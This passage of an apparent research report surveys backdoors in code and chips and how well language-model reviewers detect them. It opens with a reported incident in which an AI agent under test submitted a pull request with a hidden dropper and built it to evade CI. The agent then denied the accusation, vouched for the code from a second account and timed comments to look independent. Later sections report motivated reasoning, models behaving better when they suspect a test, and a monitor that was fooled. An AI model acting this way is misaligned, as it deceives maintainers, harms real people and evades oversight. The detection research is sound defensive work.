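In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an unrelated open-source project with a matching keyword in its name. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent planned to put a backdoor in the project's software and wait for an automatic update to install it inside the simulated network. It submitted a pull request, a proposed change for the project's maintainer to approve. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that presents the request as a fix for a crash. The change did fix a bug, but it also contained a hidden dropper, code that installs malware.

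The malicious code was discovered in two ways. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports, citing Reuters, that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer about the dropper. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to vouch for the code, but the maintainer rejected the change. At AISI, an alert on 28 July showed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff investigated the agent's activity, found the pull request and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

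The dropper did have a kind of program trigger. The Hacker News reports that it included a check meant to stop it from running in continuous integration, the automatic tests that many projects run on every proposed change. It would have run on an ordinary developer's computer.

This is almost the reverse of the rare triggers in chip research, because the condition would have been true for nearly everyone who used the code and false on the machines that tested it. If the check worked, a fuzzer could not have activated the payload on those machines with any number of inputs, but a single run on a computer that looked like a developer's might have. The trigger in *Sleeper Agents* worked in much the same way, as did the preparation code in xz, which ran only in certain environments. For software, how rarely a trigger occurs in the test environment can matter far more than how rarely it occurs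 in normal use.

Neither investigation describes a planted model trigger. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. However, the agent sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions.

A larger experiment supports the view that the behaviour did not depend on a rare cue. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples. The figure was 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1 per cent for the other four. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it stated in 89 per cent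 of samples that its tool results were fabricated.

At a rate of 60 per cent, a tester would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in five runs. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version, showed the behaviour in 0.3 per cent of samples, so a tester would need about 1,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

The lower rates for newer Anthropic models may not mean that they are safer. Those models were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that such suspicions usually led a model not to attack. The researchers therefore could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that a model did not take for a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 per cent of samples. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, tests would miss its bad behaviour for the same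 reason that automatic tests would have missed the dropper.

### Telling intent from error

A reviewer who finds a missing certificate check in AI-written code can't tell from the code whether it is a mistake, the result of a contaminated benchmark or something an attacker requested. In one of Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the agent explained that turning off the check was "needed for self-signed certificates", although the server in the task had a valid certificate. The explanation would look like an honest misunderstanding, and in a sense it was, since only the person who supplied the benchmark meant harm. Such a flaw can be deniable in Thomas and Francillon's sense.

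AI systems can provide more evidence of intent from outside the code than human programmers do. Their developers may have records of every prompt, every command and the reasoning the model wrote out before acting. They can also rerun the model from the same point with one thing changed. Roesner and Kohno used this kind of comparison to link the missing check to the contaminated benchmark, which they could not have done by examining a single program.

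Järviniemi and colleagues used it to test whether Mythos 5 had attacked the project by mistake. During the incident, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. The researchers took the agent's running summary of its work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the agent continue in a simulation. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. With 16, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

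A simple factual error therefore doesn't explain the behaviour. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have allowed the agent to carry on. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

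There is clearer evidence that the agent meant to conceal what the code did. The agent hid the dropper beside a real bug fix and tried to keep it from running during tests. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, which included a plan to delay the second account's comment so that the support would seem independent. This evidence doesn't show whether the agent meant to harm a real person, but a maintainer can decide whether to accept the code without knowing that.

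Written reasoning can also make harmful behaviour harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. Roesner and Kohno saw a similar problem when they added an AI security reviewer to one of the self-improving agents and told it to veto unsafe changes. The reviewer first approved turning off the certificate check, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the agent's solutions to the ordinary tasks were then vulnerable. In the next round, it required the agent to try a verified connection first, and all the solutions were safe.

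## What is known about AI systems as reviewers

Roesner and Kohno added a language model to their agent as a security reviewer. It was inconsistent, but a reviewer like this could still be valuable if it catches backdoors that tests miss.

### Reading a trigger without satisfying it

A test has to satisfy a backdoor's trigger before it can detect the effect, but a reader can start with either the trigger or the code that causes the effect. In the altered version of sudo, a reader might first notice the comparison with "let_me_in" or the line that replaces the result with success.

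Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanWhisper*, describe a Trojan in an AES circuit. A counter advances only when one byte of the message and one byte of the key have particular values, and the Trojan blocks encryption when the counter reaches 255. With random messages and keys, both bytes match about once in 65,536 clock cycles, so a random test would need at least 255 × 65,536 cycles on average, or about 17 million, to trigger the Trojan. The trigger and payload together are fewer than 20 lines of design code.

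An AI reviewer can find even a trigger that only the attacker can satisfy. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini compared a compiled version of xz containing the backdoor with an earlier version. The two versions differed in 79 functions, and both models ranked the malicious ones among the five most suspicious. GPT-5 classified the change as malicious. GPT-5 mini classified it as benign when using its own summaries, but as malicious when using GPT-5's. This is only one case, and the attack had been public for more than a year, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

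### Detection rates and false alarms

BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma, tests whether AI agents can find planted backdoors in compiled programs. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, and Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives results for more models. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a tool that reviews the source code in every pull request at the software company Datadog.

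Other studies cover malicious packages, which attackers upload to public collections for programmers to install. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on packages from PyPI. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares tools for npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. For chips, *TrojanLoC* includes a test of two general-purpose models, and Faruque and colleagues tested three.

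| Study and material | Model | Cases | Detected | False alarms | Could the model run tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quesma, compiled programs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 tasks, some with clean programs | 49% | 17% | Yes |
| Quesma, compiled programs | GPT-5.2 Codex, extra-high setting | Same tasks | 46% | 0% | Yes |
| Lamb and colleagues, pull requests | Not named | Hundreds | At least 87% | 0.03% | No |
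| Ryan and colleagues, Python packages | 13 models, including GPT-4.1 | 10 malicious, 93 harmless | At least half, in 98% of configurations | Often above 10% | No |
| *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* | A model given similar known attacks | About 6,400 malicious versions | 94% | 108 in total | No |
| *TrojanLoC*, chip modules | GPT-4o | 4,407, about 80% infected | 94% | About 4% | No |
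| *TrojanLoC*, chip modules | GPT-4o mini | Same modules | 85% | About 7% | No |
| Faruque and colleagues, chip designs | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 | 14 infected, none clean | 100%, or 86–100% after rewriting | No clean designs to test | No |

Some of these figures are calculated from others in the same source. For example, Lamb and colleagues report a "balanced accuracy" above 93.5 per cent, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that the tool passes. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the detection rate must be above 87 per cent.

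All of these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so current models may have higher detection rates.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit gives agents a program without its source code and with most of the original names removed. The agents can use Ghidra and Radare2, which translate machine code into something closer to source code. In most tasks, an agent has to report the backdoor and identify the function that contains it. Grabowski and colleagues describe the backdoors as fairly easy for a skilled person to spot, yet Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in their first results, found only 49 per cent. Across all models, 28 per cent of the tests on clean programs produced a false alarm.

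GPT-5.2 Codex found 9 per cent of the backdoors at its ordinary reasoning setting and 46 per cent at its extra-high setting. It raised no false alarms at the higher setting, which is encouraging, but it was tested on few clean programs. Even after 30 clean programs without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

In one example of how the agents search, researchers made a web server run any command sent in an undocumented header. Claude Opus 4.5 first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing useful. It then looked for code that could run commands, found a function that did so, and worked back to the header that triggered it. The search took less than five minutes. The agent didn't have to guess the header, but the function's name mentioned a "debug header", which helped make the function suspicious.

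In the other example, the researchers added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that manages network addresses, to make it run commands sent in a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the code that ran the commands but decided it was probably a legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the commands came from, so in Thomas and Francillon's terms, it found the payload but not the input source.

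*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have strong security skills on source code but still struggle with compiled programs. Working without source code probably explains some of this difficulty.

### Malicious packages and pull requests

Ryan and colleagues collected 4,070 packages, but to save money they used only 103 of them to test whether models could tell malicious packages from harmless ones. The models seldom missed many of the ten malicious packages, but in 51 per cent of the configurations, most of the packages they flagged were harmless. In those configurations, a model that found all ten malicious packages also flagged at least 11 of the 93 harmless ones.

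The results also varied with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. With one type of prompt, changing only the temperature took Qwen3 Coder from the lowest possible score to a perfect one. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect throughout, but ten malicious packages are too few to show how often it would miss one.

The npm study suggests that the instructions given to a model can make it dismiss correct findings. One tool, SocketAI, instructed the model to challenge its earlier judgments, which systematically weakened correct detections. The tool also read at most 20 files per package, which left some payloads unread. A more successful tool gave the model examples of similar attacks from a collection based on more than 8,000 security reports. This is a good way to recognise known kinds of attack, but the collection may contain nothing similar to a new kind of backdoor.

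Datadog's tool has the best combination of detection and false alarms in the table, but the company also sells the technology. Lamb and colleagues report that early versions flagged over 10 per cent of harmless changes. They reduced this to 0.03 per cent over six months by improving the prompt, adding examples and telling the model to ignore certain safe patterns. They do not explain how they measured the lower rate. A single false alarm in the test set of a few hundred pull requests would be more than 0.1 per cent, so the figure must come from elsewhere, possibly from the tool's use at the company.

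The tool gives the model the changed code and some information about its origin. The model's judgments became less reliable on long changes, so the tool splits large changes into pieces and reports the whole change if any piece looks malicious. As a result, the model may see a condition without the code that the condition controls.

### Trojans in chip designs

GPT-4o's results in *TrojanLoC* look strong for a model with no special training in chip design. The researchers removed comments and variable names that would have given the Trojans away. But GPT-4.1 generated the Trojans by altering existing designs, and Trojans written by one model may share features that make them easier to recognise.

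*TrojanLoC*'s main method uses models trained on chip code to turn the text into numbers, then trains a separate classifier on those numbers. It found about 99 per cent of infected modules. It could also identify individual Trojan lines, and its score on that task rose from 0.81 to 0.88 out of 1 when it was also given a few neighbouring lines. The researchers explain that a trigger condition and its payload are often only a few lines apart.

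Faruque and colleagues tested three AI models on only 14 hardware designs, all of which contained Trojans. The longest design was based on a circuit of 768 lines. All three models found every Trojan in the original versions. After the researchers renamed variables and restructured the code, Gemini 1.5 Pro still found all 14, while the other two models found 12 each. Because none of the designs was clean, a model could get a perfect detection rate by reporting a Trojan in every one. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models could screen real chips, most of which have no Trojan.

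### Whether models miss triggers more often than payloads

Ryan and colleagues come closest to measuring this in a second experiment, in which they asked the models which of 47 labels applied to each of the 370 malicious packages. They do not divide the labels into triggers and payloads, but several labels clearly describe one or the other.

| Label | What it describes | Found when present | Correct when reported |
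|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional payload trigger | Trigger | 23% | 70% |
| Shell command execution | Payload | 71% | 86% |
| Reverse shell | Payload | 70% | 31% |
| File deletion | Payload | 40% | 79% |
| Data exfiltration | Payload | 35% | 82% |

The models missed 77 per cent of conditional triggers but only 29 per cent of shell commands. This suggests that they detect a conspicuous payload more readily than the condition that controls it. But they also missed 65 per cent of cases where a package sent data to an attacker, so payloads are not always easy to detect.

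The models were least likely to detect code that bypasses certificate checks, which they identified only 2 per cent of the time. Agents learned to write the same kind of flaw from Roesner and Kohno's contaminated benchmark. However, only about seven of the 385 files in the experiment had this label, and the models may have concentrated on more obvious signs of malice in those files.

There are other reasons not to treat these figures as separate detection rates for triggers and payloads. The experiment included no harmless packages, and a model that omitted the trigger label might still have flagged the code because of its payload. Only about 15 per cent of the files had a conditional trigger. Many of the others ran their harmful code during installation, which makes them more like always-on Trojans than the sudo backdoor.

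*TrojanWhisper* appears to show the opposite, because its scores for locating trigger lines were 0.82 and 0.98 for the two best models, compared with 0.46 and 0.32 for payload lines. But Faruque and colleagues calculate the trigger score as

lines correctly labelled as trigger ÷ all lines labelled as trigger

GPT-4o's scores mean that 98 per cent of the lines it identified as trigger lines were correct, compared with 32 per cent for payload lines. The scores do not measure how many lines of either kind it missed. The study also counts a Trojan as detected if the model finds either the trigger or the payload.

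*TrojanLoC* labels trigger and payload lines separately in its data but combines them in its results. None of these studies measures how often a language model recognises the trigger and the payload of the same backdoor, and none makes a trigger rarer while keeping the payload the same.

It is therefore an inference, not a measured result, that the difficulty of activating rare triggers does not carry over to reviewers that read code. The reasoning is that a test needs two things to go right, while a reader may need only one:

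chance that a test succeeds = chance of activating the trigger × chance of detecting the effect

chance that a reader succeeds = 1 − (chance of missing the trigger × chance of missing the payload)

The second formula assumes that the reader's chances of recognising the trigger and the payload are independent. If a reader recognises 23 per cent of triggers and 71 per cent of payloads, as the models did for conditional triggers and shell commands, the chance of recognising at least one is 1 − (0.77 × 0.29), or about 78 per cent. If the reader had to recognise both, the chance would be only 16 per cent. In practice, the two chances are probably related, because long or confusing code can hide both parts.

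Reading the code can also reveal triggers that depend on the date or the computer, such as the check in Claude Mythos 5's dropper. But a reader may not examine the relevant code or, as in the dnsmasq example, may find it and judge it harmless. Reading the source does not help if the attacker makes the change in a compiler or inside a chip's standard cells.

### Finding bugs and finding backdoors

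Language models are now good at finding accidental vulnerabilities. Claude, for example, found hundreds in open-source libraries that fuzzing had missed. This suggests that models can also find backdoors that take the form of bugs, since finding a missing length check doesn't require knowing why it is missing.

The evidence is weaker for explicit backdoors. The altered sudo contains no programming error, so a reviewer has to know that sudo should not accept a second password. Following data through a program helps in finding both bugs and backdoors, but a high score for finding bugs does not show that a model can recognise unauthorised behaviour.

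A reviewer can reject dangerous code without deciding whether somebody planted it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an account of an industry meeting on software security, records the view that intent can only be inferred from the outcomes of a commit. Inferring intent this way is reasonable when the effect is clearly harmful, but harder when the same function could be a backdoor or an undocumented support feature.

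*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) recommends testing a review agent on vulnerabilities from the organisation's own code. Few organisations could test this way for backdoors because documented attacks are rare and real samples are hard to obtain, as Kokkonis and colleagues note. Datadog supplements real attacks with simulated ones and has its own security staff try to deceive the tool, which is a more direct test of backdoor detection than counting the bugs a model can find.

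### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one code change in 10,000 contains a backdoor, and a reviewer detects 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless changes. In a million changes, the reviewer would find 90 of the 100 backdoors and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless changes. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about one in 112, would be real.

Finding every backdoor would improve this only to one in 101. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as the table shows for the same million changes and a 90 per cent detection rate.

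| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 28%, the BinaryAudit average | 279,972 | 1 in 3,112 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.2%, Lily on commits | about 2,000 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.03%, Datadog's tool | about 300 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.001%, the limit Grabowski and colleagues suggest | about 10 | 9 in 10 |

Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 100 false alarms a week, compared with three at the rate the company reports.

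The share of real alarms also depends on how common attacks are. In *TrojanLoC*, where four out of five modules were infected, 99 per cent of GPT-4o's alarms were correct. If one module in 1,000 were infected, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only about 2 per cent of its alarms correct. Malicious packages on PyPI are more common than infected modules in this example. *MalGuard* (2025) describes an automated detector that scanned 64,348 new PyPI packages and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the false alarms were harmless test packages that used functions common in malicious software.

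PyPI introduced its own malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). The paper presents a detector set to flag only 0.1 per cent of harmless packages. Over 37 days, it found 92 malicious packages and raised 81 false alarms, few enough for PyPI's maintainers to check. But it missed 57 per cent of the malicious packages.

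The effort needed to check an alarm also depends on how clearly it identifies the problem. Lily reports the lines involved in the trigger and its effect, and its reports on backdoored releases averaged 12 lines or fewer for every program tested. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, 74 per cent of the models' answers mixed correct labels with incorrect ones and left some out. The researchers recommend using language models to decide which packages a person should examine, but not relying on them to explain what a malicious package does.
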